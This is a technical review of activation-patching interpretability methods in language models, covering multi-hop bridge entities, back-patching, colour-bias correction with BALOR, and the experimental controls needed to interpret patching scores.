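All the templates in the GPT-J test end with the placeholder, and the grid might look different if they didn't. When the placeholder comes last, the model predicts the answer from the patched position, so it can use a state that already encodes "New York City" in a form close to the output, even if the patch is near the top of the network. In "The capital of x is", attention must first carry the information from "x" to "is" in the layers after the patch.

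The transfer from "x" to "is" must happen by a certain layer, which was around 18 to 20 in the 28-layer Llama model that Agarwal tested. In a similar model, patching a state into "x" after layer 22 would probably fail even if the state plainly encoded "Paris", because the layers that move the information to "is" would have already run. The empty cells at the top of the grid show only that the patch came too late, but a researcher using this template might read them as evidence that the model hadn't yet recalled the capital.

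Contamination also starts one token earlier in this template. At "is", the lower layers attend to the ordinary "x", so even the first generated token depends partly on the letter. But the patch does not change the information that "is" has already received from "The capital of", whereas in "The largest city in x" it overwrites the relation at the position where the answer forms. The template that ends with the placeholder is therefore better for testing whether a late state already contains the attribute. The one that ends with "is" may do better at middle target layers, because the relation is partly in place before the state is patched in, but researchers would have to compare the two directly to find out.

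A related experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues gives some evidence of when an inserted state comes too late. Each question requires two facts, such as which company created Visual Basic Script and who its current chief executive is. In Vicuna 13B, the researchers inserted the state for the company's description at the end of the words "The current CEO of". For most source layers, patches into layers 6 to 16 worked best. The researchers suggest that by later layers the model has already processed the relation and can no longer apply it to a newly inserted company. Patches also succeeded more often on average when the target layer was no higher than the source layer. The state never skips a layer in these cases, which fits the reading of the GPT-J grid. However, the experiment had only 46 questions and counted a question as a success if any pair of layers worked.

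### Evidence from other models

Few studies have replicated the layer pattern, and nobody seems to have published a full source-by-target grid for relational templates on any model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest replication, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on six of the original relations with two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, and averaged accuracy over source layers 1 to 15. For Llama, which has 32 layers, the researchers first averaged over all source layers and got lower accuracy. This is consistent with a decline in the later layers, but an average can't show where the decline begins or whether it affects every relation.

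The target layer also seems to matter in Llama. Inserting a state from layer 15 into the first layer worked much less well than allowing any target layer, so an early target layer is not enough for success. In the GPT-J heatmaps, early and middle target layers work better overall, but the very bottom of the network may be a poor place to insert a state that 15 layers have already processed.

When Li and colleagues ran their jobs one after another instead of in parallel, Llama's average accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and accuracy on the sport relation rose from 0.73 to 0.86. They attribute this to non-determinism and call the method "often inconsistent" for analysis. A difference of 11 points between two runs of the same test is large enough to hide a moderate difference between neighbouring layers, so a new layer curve would need several runs for each point.

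Other results cover only parts of the pattern. Morand and colleagues found an advantage for middle-layer states across several Pythia and Phi models, but only for recovering names. Agarwal found that the switch came after about 60 to 90% of the layers in four models, which gives a rough upper limit for target layers in templates that continue after the placeholder. Neither study tests whether the early-layer advantage over a probe, the most distinctive part of the GPT-J result, appears in newer models.

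## Subjects the prompt describes but does not name

In the test on GPT-J, the source text always contained the subject's name, so an inserted state could succeed just by identifying the subject. The two-step questions that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used are harder because the source text describes the subject without naming it. For example, "the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script" combines the facts that Microsoft created Visual Basic Script and that Satya Nadella runs Microsoft. Researchers call Microsoft a bridge entity here because it is the attribute in the first fact and the subject in the second.

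### Why copying a name cannot explain a success

The researcher runs the model on the whole question and saves the state at "Script", the last token. She then reruns the question and replaces the state at "of", the token just before the description, with the saved one. If the saved state works like a company's name, the model has a much easier phrase to finish, close to "The current CEO of Microsoft".

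Inserting the embedding of "France" is equivalent to typing the name, but in "the company that created Visual Basic Script", the embedding of the last token, "Script", doesn't identify Microsoft. Attention can bring in information from the earlier tokens, but it can't copy the name "Microsoft" because the phrase doesn't contain it. Some layer has to use the model's weights to link the product to the company.

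A correct answer doesn't show which run did each step. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suppose that the source run worked out Microsoft and the target run then looked up its chief executive. But the saved state might only combine "Visual Basic Script" with the idea of a creator, leaving both steps to the layers above the patch. The source run might also have gone further than Microsoft. Its prompt is the whole question, so the state at "Script" can draw on "The current CEO of" and may already favour Nadella. The patch would then have moved a nearly finished answer to a position where the model could output it. Taking the state from "the company that created Visual Basic Script" alone would exclude this last explanation, since that text doesn't mention a chief executive.

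The description also remains in the target prompt, after the patched position. On their project page, Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that the second run uses a modified attention mask, which changes which tokens each position can attend to. If the mask hides the description, the inserted state is the model's only information about the company. Otherwise, the model can also identify the company from the description.

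### Forty-six questions

Ghandeharioun and colleagues built the questions by joining every pair of facts from Hernandez and colleagues in which the attribute of one fact is the subject of the other. This produced 1,104 questions. They kept the 46 for which Vicuna 13B completes both facts correctly when prompted with each separately, so missing knowledge of one fact cannot explain a wrong answer to the combined question.

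Few of the 46 questions resemble the Microsoft example. Thirty-three ask for the capital, largest city, language or currency of a food's country of origin. Hussein and colleagues give the example of the largest city in sushi's country of origin, Tokyo. Seven questions ask for the chief executive of the company behind a product, four ask for the father of a chief executive, and two ask for a grandparent.

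Without patching, Vicuna answered 19.57% of the questions correctly. With chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering, the figure was 35.71%, and with patching it was 50%.

The 19.57% and 50% figures correspond to 9 and 23 of 46 questions, but no whole number of questions out of 46 gives the 35.71% reported for chain-of-thought prompting. The nearest counts, 16 and 17, give 34.78% and 36.96%. Since 35.71% does match 5 of 14, 10 of 28 or 15 of 42, Ghandeharioun and colleagues may have scored this method on a smaller set, but they give no explanation. One guess is that they dropped the four questions about a chief executive's father, which would leave 42. If the sets differ, the results for patching and chain-of-thought prompting are not directly comparable.

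The scoring differs too, because patching counts as correct if it succeeds at any of the 1,600 pairs of layers in a 40-layer model. Lucky hits are more likely for a country's language or currency than for a chief executive, and the overall 50% combines both kinds of question. Several foods may also come from the same country, so the 46 questions may not be independent. Hussein and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, with chain-of-thought prompting as a familiar reference point, and warn that the findings are not conclusive.

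### When the bridge entity becomes readable

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of question on a much larger scale in *Hopping Too Late*, generating 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their running example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

They first removed questions that the model could answer by association. If it answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is", it was guessing a famous spouse, and if it gave the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", it was linking the song directly to her. More than 70,000 questions per model remained. For each model, they then selected a few hundred that it answered correctly and a few hundred that it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

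To find out when the bridge entity appears, they used a Patchscope whose target prompt describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, so that the model describes the patched entity. They inserted the state at "Imagine" from every source layer into every target layer, sampled three continuations each time, and recorded the lowest source layer that yielded John Lennon. They did the same for Yoko Ono with the state at "is", the last token of the question. The table shows the results for questions that the models answered correctly.

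| Model | Layers | Bridge entity found at subject's last token | Average first layer | Answer found at last token | Average first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

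In every model, the bridge entity appears on average at a lower layer than the answer. Biran and colleagues conclude that the lower layers resolve the description and the upper layers then use the result to find the answer. To check that the information moves from the subject's last token to the prompt's last token, they blocked attention between these tokens over seven layers at a time. They also used two methods of reading the bridge entity at the prompt's last token. At least one of the three methods gave some sign of the transfer in 71 to 97% of questions, mostly in the middle layers. The blocking experiment alone would give a lower figure.

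These readings have the same problem as reading "Paris" from "France". John Lennon is an attribute of the song "Imagine", so a good description of the song would mention him. Biran and colleagues looked for continuations about the bridge entity, but a state that only identified the song could pass their test unless their matching excluded passing mentions.

### Moving late states back

Biran and colleagues suspected that the models got questions wrong because they identified the bridge entity too late. If a model works out John Lennon only in a high layer, the remaining layers may not store the fact about his wife. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average for wrong answers than for correct ones. The difference was clearest in Llama 3 8B, where the average was layer 11.9 for wrong answers and 8.9 for correct ones. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity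 appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers.

They tested the idea by back-patching. They saved a state from a high layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the state at the same position in a lower layer, so that it went through the layers in between a second time. For 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, at least one choice of layers produced the right one. Pythia 6.9B had the highest rate, when they moved the state at the subject's last token. In the four Llama models, moving the state at the question's last token worked better, which may mean that finding the answer fails more often than resolving the description.

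Ghandeharioun and colleagues' results are similar in size to those from back-patching. If patching kept all nine of Vicuna's original correct answers, it corrected 14 of the other 37, or 38%. Back-patching corrected 32% or 36% of the wrong answers from Llama 2 13B, a model of the same size, depending on the position.

A model with $L$ layers offers

$$\frac{L(L-1)}{2}$$

ways to move a state to a lower layer, which is 496 for 32 layers and 3,160 for 80. Here too one success is enough, which makes another result look stronger than it is. Back-patching left 100% of the originally correct answers correct, but that only requires one harmless choice for each question, and moving a state down by a single layer will often change almost nothing. Biran and colleagues say plainly that back-patching is not a practical way to get answers, since only some choices of layer work, and that chain-of-thought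 prompting would be far more effective.

### When the answer becomes readable first

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested whether this order holds for longer chains of facts. They used the same description prompt on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with questions of two to four steps from the MQuAKE benchmark. They compared the lowest layer at which the first bridge entity is readable at the subject's last token with the lowest layer at which the final answer is readable at the question's last token. In a layer-order inversion, the answer becomes readable at a lower layer than the bridge entity.

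The table below shows Llama 3 8B's averages for the questions it answers correctly. The last column covers only the 258, 185 and 116 questions in which both entities were readable.

| Steps | First bridge entity, unfiltered | Answer, unfiltered | First bridge entity, filtered | Answer, filtered | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.43 | 11.53 | 37.2% |
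| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 4.67 | 7.44 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.88 | 5.10 | 69.8% |

In Llama, the answer came before the first bridge entity on average only for four-step questions. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average at every length, although only 42 four-step questions were available. Even among Llama's two-step questions, where the average order agrees with Biran and colleagues, the answer came first in more than a third of cases.

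Liu and colleagues noticed that states from low layers can produce random text, which often includes common entities such as countries and cities. If one of these happens to be the bridge entity or the answer, the method records a very early layer for it. To reduce this problem, they discarded the generated texts least similar to the question, either across the whole dataset or separately for each question. The table's filtered columns use the per-question filter, which kept only the most similar 10% of texts.

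Milder filters changed little, but removing 90% of the texts changed some results a lot. In four-step questions, applying this filter across the dataset raised the average first layer for the answer at the subject's last token from 4.64 to 10.26. It also shrank the inversion at four steps from 1.4 layers to 0.2. The inversion kept its direction, but a first layer is the minimum over many attempts, so a single chance hit in an early layer is enough to set it. The filter also doesn't remove plausible guesses, because a country's name resembles a question about countries whether or not the hidden state contained it.

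Liu and colleagues propose that the last token can recall a likely answer directly from the wording of the question, alongside any step-by-step computation. To test whether this early answer affects the output, they inserted damaged activations into an otherwise normal run and measured how far the correct answer's probability fell. In GPT-J, damage to the last tokens in low layers mattered more than damage at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, damage to the last tokens mattered much less than damage at the subject. The evidence that the early answer matters is strongest in GPT-J, but the reversal in average order appears only in Llama 3.

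They also think back-patching works because the moved state strengthens the early recall of the answer, whereas Biran and colleagues think it gives the model access to facts stored in lower layers. Both explanations predict that some choice of layers will correct a wrong answer, so the correction rate alone cannot show which is right.

### What "some pair of layers" leaves open

Two-step questions are better evidence than named subjects that a state can represent something absent from the text. When the state at the end of a description works as a company or a country, one of the two runs must have recalled a fact. In the questions Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge entity was often readable within the first third of the network. This is good evidence that the model can compute the entity from states at those layers, which is the third of the four senses of "contain". It is weaker evidence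 that the model computes the entity before the answer, because Liu and colleagues show that the order in which the two first become readable varies between questions and depends on the filter.

Success for some pair of layers shows that the model gives the right answer after at least one intervention, but not that one pair, chosen in advance, would work across questions.

Even a fixed pair could succeed by disturbing the run in a way that lets the model answer from the words still in the prompt. To rule this out, the researcher could keep "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script" as the target prompt and insert the state from the end of "the company that created Photoshop". If the inserted state supplies the company, the model should name Adobe's chief executive. If it still names Microsoft's, the answer came from the description in the target prompt.

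## When the prompt supplies the answer

Unlike a two-step question, a relational template such as "The official currency of x" doesn't describe the subject, so its wording cannot reveal the subject. The model can still complete the template with a correct attribute that did not come from the hidden state, in at least three ways.

- The template may have a default completion. If GPT-J tends to write "dollar" after "The official currency of" whatever vector stands at "x", it will be right for every country that uses a dollar.
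- The relation may have few possible answers. A substance can be a solid, a liquid or a gas, and trying 28 target layers gives the model many chances to name the right one.
- The model may strongly associate the subject with one attribute. If the source text mentions a green broccoli, the model may answer "green" after patching only because most broccoli is green. If the text mentions a purple broccoli, the same association can produce "green" again, and this time the answer misreports the source.

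### Defaults and short lists of answers

If a template produced the same default answer whatever state was inserted, its accuracy would be the share of facts for which that answer is correct. That share can be sizeable, like the 17% that Hernandez and colleagues' linear function matched without using the subject.

Filtering for known facts can make the problem worse. Suppose a model doesn't know the currencies of 40 small countries and writes "dollar" for all of them. If 12 of the 40 use a dollar, the filter keeps those 12 and discards the other 28, so the test set includes 12 facts that the model gets right by default, without knowing anything about the country. Biran and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by removing two-step questions that their models could still answer with part of the question missing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not do this in their test on GPT-J, and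 they compared their method only with a probe, which cannot detect defaults caused by the template.

Short lists of answers matter because one success at any target layer is enough. If a relation has $k$ equally likely answers and the 28 target layers yield $m$ independent guesses, the chance that at least one guess is right is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^m$$

| Possible answers | 1 guess | 3 guesses | 6 guesses |
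|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (substance phase) | 33% | 70% | 91% |
| 14 (country currency) | 7% | 20% | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Six independent guesses would therefore roughly match patching's 91.9% on substance phase. Matching its 51.0% on currency would take about ten guesses, or fewer if they favoured common currencies. The published scores for these two relations can't rule out that GPT-J was guessing, though they don't show that it was.

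### The purple broccoli

A familiar association is harder to detect than a default because the answers it produces change with the subject. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these associations by giving models source sentences that contradict them.

They started with 1,202 object names from an image dataset and counted which colours appear most often with each name in RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's training text. After they removed words with no usable colour, 1,146 nouns remained, each with a primary colour (the most frequent) and a secondary colour (the next). They asked each model questions such as "The color of a broccoli is green or purple?", once with the colours in each order. If the model chose the primary colour both times, they classed the noun as biased for that model. The number of biased nouns ranged from 166 for Llama 2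 7B to 516 for Qwen3 4B.

The patching test has three steps.

1. The model reads a source sentence with the secondary colour, such as "Here is a purple broccoli".
2. The researchers insert the state for "broccoli" in place of "x" in "The color of x is green or purple?". If a noun has several tokens, they repeat the "x" and patch every token.
3. They repeat the test with the two colours in the opposite order and average the results. The show rate is the share of replies that give the colour from the source sentence.

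Across the four models, the show rate was on average 18.84% lower for biased nouns than for the others, with differences ranging from 11.84% to 28.47%. Gong and colleagues conclude that the model's associations override information in the patched state. For biased nouns, the show rate ranged from 23.4% for Llama 3 8B to 48.2% for Qwen3 4B.

They also ran a version without the two options. Its target prompt gives several other nouns with their secondary colours and ends with "the color of x is", so the model has to produce the colour itself. Show rates fell to between 5.4% and 18.4%. Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of possible answers; short answer lists have the opposite effect.

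Some of the gap between the two groups comes from how the nouns were selected. A noun counts as biased only if the model chooses the primary colour in both orders when it reads the noun in plain text. Without any source sentence, the biased nouns would have a show rate of about 0%. Every other noun failed that test in at least one order, so its rate would be about 50% or more, as long as the model always names one of the two colours. A gap would appear even if the inserted states carried no information about colour, so its size does not measure how strongly associations override what the states contain.

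A show rate of 50% can also come from an inserted state so damaged that it identifies neither the colour nor the vegetable. If the model then always picked the first option, its show rate would be exactly 50%, averaged over the two orders. This seems to happen in practice. Gong and colleagues ran the same kind of test on gender, culture and age, using pairs such as "young" and "old" for occupations. On age, Llama 3.2 1B scored exactly 50.00% with ordinary patching, with two of three instructions to rely only on the input, and with the correction they propose. So a show rate that rises from 23% toward 50% could mean either that the state now conveys "purple" or that it no longer conveys "broccoli".

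The evidence that word frequency causes the bias is moderate. A one-standard-deviation increase in the frequency gap between the two colours multiplied the odds of bias by 5.7 to 9.3, depending on the model. But the gap poorly predicted which nouns were biased, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.58 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both results could hold if a few nouns have very large gaps and most have small ones.

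### Did the state hold the colour?

The claim that patching was unfaithful assumes that the state for "broccoli" contained "purple". Attention could have moved information about the colour into that state, because "purple" comes before "broccoli" in the source sentence, but the model had no particular need to store it there. If the state only identified the vegetable, "green" would be an accurate report of what the model can compute from it.

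Gong and colleagues address this with two layer checks, which they also use to choose a patching layer for each model. The first appends a question, "What color is broccoli?", to the source sentence and uses the logit lens to measure how far the score for "purple" exceeds the score for "green" at each layer. The question is meant to make the model process the colour, but it cannot change the state for "broccoli", which comes before it. So either they applied the lens to that state and the question made no difference, or they applied it to a later token and tested a different state from the one they patched.

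They also rescale the results to run from 0 to 1 across layers. The highest-scoring layer is therefore the one that favours "purple" most, but "purple" may not be ahead even there.

For the second check, they trained a linear probe to sort nouns by colour and took its direction for "purple". They then calculated how the probability of "purple" in the target run responds to small changes in the inserted state, and compared the direction of steepest change with the probe's direction. A strong match means adding more "purple" to the state would affect the answer, but it does not show that the state already contained any. Because the researchers used the absolute value of the match, a direction that lowers the probability of "purple" would score as high as one that raises it. They do not report how often the probe finds the right colour in the patched states.

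The two checks were almost uncorrelated across the four models (rank correlations from −0.147 to 0.010). Gong and colleagues take this to mean that the checks complement each other, but the correlations could also be this low if one check were mostly noise. Their combined score gives the lens four times the weight of the probe comparison and selects layer 13 for Llama 2 7B, 11 for Llama 3.2 1B, 21 for Llama 3 8B and 24 for Qwen3 4B. They chose the weighting for its performance, but other weightings would have led to only two or three different layers per model. Using one layer for every noun is also stricter than accepting a success at any layer.

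A more direct test would change only the colour in the source sentence. A researcher could take the state for "broccoli" from "Here is a purple broccoli", "Here is a green broccoli" and "Here is a broccoli", and insert each state into the same template at the same layer. If "purple" became more likely only with the first state, that state must have carried the colour. Gong and colleagues always used the secondary colour, so their results don't allow this comparison.

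Some of the states probably held the noun's colour, though the evidence is indirect. The models chose the primary colour for every biased noun when given its name, but after patching they sometimes gave the secondary one. They did so for 5.4% to 18.4% of nouns in the version without options, where a guess is unlikely to be right.

### Subtracting the model's habit

Gong and colleagues correct for this by estimating the model's preference without the source sentence and subtracting it. Their method, BALOR ("bias alignment through logit recalibration"), changes only the output scores. They avoided retraining the model because that would change the hidden states a researcher wants to inspect.

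The method uses two prompts. The target prompt $T$ is the usual template with the patched "x". The contrastive prompt $T^*$ has the noun itself in place of the "x" and no patch, as in "The color of broccoli is green or purple?". If $l(y \mid T)$ and $l(y \mid T^*)$ are the scores, or logits, that the model gives token $y$ after each prompt, the corrected probability is

$$p(y) = \operatorname{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, l(y \mid T) - \alpha\, l(y \mid T^*)\big]$$

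The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary patching. The researchers recommend adding each chosen token to both prompts, so that the patch remains the only difference between them.

Suppose the logits are as follows, with $\alpha = 1$.

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Patched template $T$ | 5 | 4 |
| Contrastive prompt $T^*$ | 7 | 2 |
| Corrected score, $2 \times T - T^*$ | 3 | 6 |

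Ordinary patching would give the answer "green", since green scores 5 and purple scores 4. But green leads by only 1 point in the patched template, compared with 5 points when the model reads the word "broccoli", and the correction raises purple's score relative to green's because of this drop. Purple then wins by 3 points, and its probability (counting only these two tokens) rises from 27% to 95%. Any $\alpha$ above 0.25 would reverse the answer.

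Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, had already used this formula, which they called context-aware decoding. They compared a model's output with and without a source document, and the method raised a measure of factual accuracy in LLaMA's summaries by 14.3%. In BALOR, the inserted state replaces the document.

The table shows the results on the biased colour nouns.

| Model | Options listed: patching | Options listed: with BALOR | No options: patching | No options: with BALOR |
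|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1% | 49.4% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4% | 56.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 68.9% |

BALOR also did better than the alternatives on most of the other tasks. Instructions to use only the evidence in the input had inconsistent effects. One such instruction raised Llama 3.2 1B's show rate on colours from 39.1% to 58.6% but lowered Qwen3 4B's from 48.2% to 46.6%. On gender without options, the same instruction did better than BALOR with Llama 2 7B, reaching 82.1% compared with 37.7%.

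The paper's abstract describes its largest gain as a relative improvement of 33%, which understates it. Llama 3 8B rose from 23.4% to 56.4%, a gain of 33 percentage points. The gains in the table's first two columns match the range of peak gains that Gong and colleagues report from trying different values of $\alpha$. The main results may therefore use the best value for each model, chosen using the same nouns the results are measured on. This probably matters little for the overall conclusion, since the recommended version improved on patching at every value they tried from 0.4 to 4.

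### When the source agrees with the habit

The formula amplifies any difference between the two prompts, whatever caused it. Let $d$ be the lead of "green" over "purple" in the patched template and $d^*$ its lead in the contrastive prompt. The corrected lead is

$$(1+\alpha)\,d - \alpha\,d^*$$

so purple wins whenever $d$ is less than $\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d^*$. With $\alpha = 1$, this happens as soon as patching cuts green's lead by more than half. The next table keeps $d^*$ at 5 and supposes four different inserted states.

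| What the inserted state conveys | Green's lead after patching | Corrected lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli, and that it is purple | 1 | −3 | Purple |
| Broccoli, with no colour | 5 | 5 | Green |
| A green broccoli, but faintly | 2 | −1 | Purple |
| Nothing recognisable | 0 | −5 | Purple |

In the third row, the source sentence matched the model's default answer, and the correction changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the fourth row, the correction produced "purple" from a hidden state that encoded no colour.

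The experiments can't show how often this happens, because Gong and colleagues report BALOR only for biased nouns with the secondary colour in the source sentence. With two options, "purple" is then always the correct answer, and a method that rejected the model's usual choice would score 100%. Removing the options only partly solves the problem. If the correction pushes "green" down, the next colour the model associates with broccoli may rank first, and the researchers chose the source colours because they were the second most common. A source sentence about a blue broccoli would be a better test.

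Over-correction can be severe in experiments with documents. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested context-aware decoding on questions that a model answers correctly without help, using documents that contained the right answer. With $\alpha = 1$, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 64.75% to 21.25% for Llama 3 8B, from 82.75% to 25% for Mistral 7B, and from 93.75% to 72.5% for Llama 2 13B, the least affected of the four models.

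Some of this damage would matter less for patching. Asked which country has the most pyramids, the over-corrected Llama 3 8B copied a sentence about Sudan from the document instead of answering "Sudan". That output fails an exact-match test but would pass a test that looks for the attribute within 20 tokens. Other failures would count against any method. Qwen2.5 7B shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Mistral sometimes wrote rows of underscores. Jiang and colleagues explain that a large $\alpha$ can promote tokens that are very unlikely under both prompts, if they are slightly less unlikely in the patched or document-based run.

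*CoCoA* (2025) also warns that a fixed $\alpha$ can over-correct when the document and the model agree, and *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) tries to avoid this by applying the correction only where it predicts a conflict. Jiang and colleagues amplify the document's influence if the model's top answer is more probable with the document than without it, and otherwise move back toward the model's own answer. With this rule, Llama 3 8B answered 76.75% of the same questions correctly, more than without any correction. Gong and colleagues did not test a rule of this kind on inserted states.

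A simpler option for a researcher using templates is to change the contrastive run. She could take the state for "broccoli" from a sentence that mentions no colour, patch it into the same template at the same layer, and subtract the resulting logits instead. Both runs would then contain a patch and the same traces of the placeholder "x" in the layers below it, and they would differ only in whether the source sentence mentions a colour.

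### What each control rules out

Researchers can check any template by repeating the test with the subject's state removed or replaced and counting how often the right answer still appears. This check doesn't require a theory of how the model tends to respond.

| Control | What the researcher does | What a low score rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched template | Leaves the ordinary "x" in place | That the template alone yields the answer | Defaults that appear only when some country's state is at "x" |
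| Random state of equal norm | Inserts random numbers with the same overall size | That any disturbance this large yields the answer | Whatever all realistic states have in common |
| State from text with no subject | Inserts, say, the last state of "The weather today is" | That any state from ordinary text yields it | Defaults for a particular kind of subject, such as countries |
| Another subject's state | Inserts Japan's state and checks for France's capital | That any subject of the same kind yields it | Little, if the two subjects have different attributes |
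| One pair of layers fixed in advance | Chooses the layers on other facts | That the answer came from many attempts | A default, which needs only one attempt |

Another subject's state is usually the most informative of these inserted states, because it resembles the real one in everything except the subject. Agarwal used a similar control, taking the state from a prompt about Japan's language instead of France's. The substitute subject needs a different value for the attribute being tested. If a researcher replaces France with Germany in a test on currencies, the model may answer "euro" because the state represents Germany, and she would wrongly count this as the prompt's default answer.

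If the main test accepts a success at any of 28 target layers, every control must be tried at the same 28 layers, or the comparison will favour the real hidden state. Using one fixed pair of source and target layers for both the test and the controls takes less compute and makes the scores easier to interpret.

### States from unrelated facts

An experiment on retrieving facts shows why the right control matters. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and capitals, using only sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5% of 300 test facts, but gave the capital for none of them when the prompt was "- Capital of X:".

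The model had learned the facts but could not retrieve them from the second phrasing. Another copy of the model was first trained on other countries' capitals in five phrasings, including "Capital of A: B.", and then on the test facts as before. It answered 97.7% of the "- Capital of X:" prompts correctly. A researcher whose template fails should therefore check that the model can answer it when the subject's name is typed in, as the GPT-J filter does.

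Jang and colleagues next tried to repair the failing prompt by patching. They saved the state at "is", the last token of "The capital of X is", and inserted it at the colon in "- Capital of X:". At layer 4, this raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The controls show that the state at "is" did not already contain the capital of X, although the gain in accuracy suggests that it did.

| Source of the inserted state | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 6 |
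|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is", same country | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| "The capital of X is", another country | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| "The currency of X is" | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| "The population of X is" | 92.8% | 73.5% |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Random vector of equal norm | 0% | 0% |

With a state from another country's prompt, the model still gave the capital of X, the country named in the failing prompt. The inserted state contributed almost no information about the country or capital, and only 1.2 points of the 96.3% at layer 4 depend on using the right fact. It mainly made the model respond as it does after "is". Jang and colleagues confirmed this with a single direction, calculated from the difference between prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon. These prompts were about the "value" of each country, so they didn't mention capitals or any other specific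 relation. Adding this direction to the state at the colon raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1%.

A researcher who ran only the random control would have missed this. Random vectors scored 0% and the real state scored 96.3%, which shows that a realistic state works and noise does not, but not that the state held the answer.

The table also shows why controls need to use the same layers as the main test. The state from the sentence about the weather recovers most of the effect at layer 4 and almost none at layer 6, while the gap between the right fact and another country's fact widens from 1.2 points to 7.8. When Jang and colleagues patched at the country's name instead of the end of the prompt, accuracy was 0% at every layer they tried.

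The target prompt in this experiment named the country, so the model could look up the capital from the text. In the relational template "The capital of x is", only the inserted state identifies the country. If the states for France and Japan produce "Paris" and "Tokyo" there, the explanation that fits the results of Jang and colleagues cannot fully account for those outputs.

But many templates, including all those in the GPT-J test, end with the placeholder, so the patch goes into the position from which the model answers, as it did here. The inserted state can then affect whether the model gives the right type of answer. Given the unpatched prompt "The official currency of x", GPT-J may continue with text about algebra, while patching in the state of any country might lead it to write "dollar". The unpatched template would then score close to zero, and the researcher might wrongly conclude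 that it has no default. Inserting another country's state would reveal the default.

### Correcting a raw score

Researchers can also use controls to adjust a score. Suppose a researcher tests a currency template on 100 countries and finds the right currency for 51. She then repeats the test with the same scoring rule, but replaces each country's state with that of a country that uses a different currency. The original country's currency still appears in 18 cases. These 18 cases are not evidence about what the states contain, since the template produces the answer without the right state.

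If all 18 are among the 51 successes, she removes them and counts again:

$$\frac{51 - 18}{100 - 18} = \frac{33}{82} \approx 40\%$$

She can attribute 33 of the remaining 82 answers, or 40%, to the patch, because they appeared with the right country's state and not with the wrong one. Subtracting 18 from 51 would give 33%, but that counts the 18 uninformative facts as failures. With 82 facts, the standard error of the 40% figure is about 5 points.

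The calculation depends on which facts the control answers, so she needs results for each country, not just the totals. If only 10 of the 18 were among the original successes, 41 of the remaining 82 would be successes, or 50%. She should also try several substitute countries for each fact, since a single one may fail to reveal a default answer by chance.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same logic to a trained tool that describes vectors in words. The researchers combined the vectors of words in an analogy and checked whether the description named the missing fourth word. Because the third word alone might suggest the answer, they also described its vector separately and excluded every analogy where that description mentioned the fourth word. In the remaining analogies, 77% to 82% of the combined vector's descriptions still named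 the right word.

In the currency example, the 33 remaining successes show only that the answer depended on the country's own state. Li and colleagues warn that a reading model may draw on its own knowledge of the subject, so that state may merely have identified the country.

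## Whose knowledge the answer reports

Even if every control gives the expected result, the reading model may have identified France from the inserted state and retrieved the capital from its own weights.

Li and colleagues ask whether patching and similar methods convey "privileged" information, which a researcher can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. In their example, the source model reads a text about a person named Alice, and the reading model has to name her country of origin from the resulting state. If the country comes from what the source model learned about Alice, the answer reveals something about the source model. If the state conveys only her name and the reading model fills in the rest, the researcher could have typed the name into the reading model without using the source model.

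### Answering from the text alone

A simple check is the text-only baseline, in which the reading model receives the source text and the question but no hidden state. Li and colleagues ran it on six relations from the GPT-J test, with Llama 3.1 8B as both source model and reading model. As is usual, they counted patching as correct if it succeeded at any target layer.

They also tested a trained decoder from LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt that trains a copy of the model on example questions and answers about inserted states. The decoder receives the states of all the tokens in the source text and has one attempt at each question.

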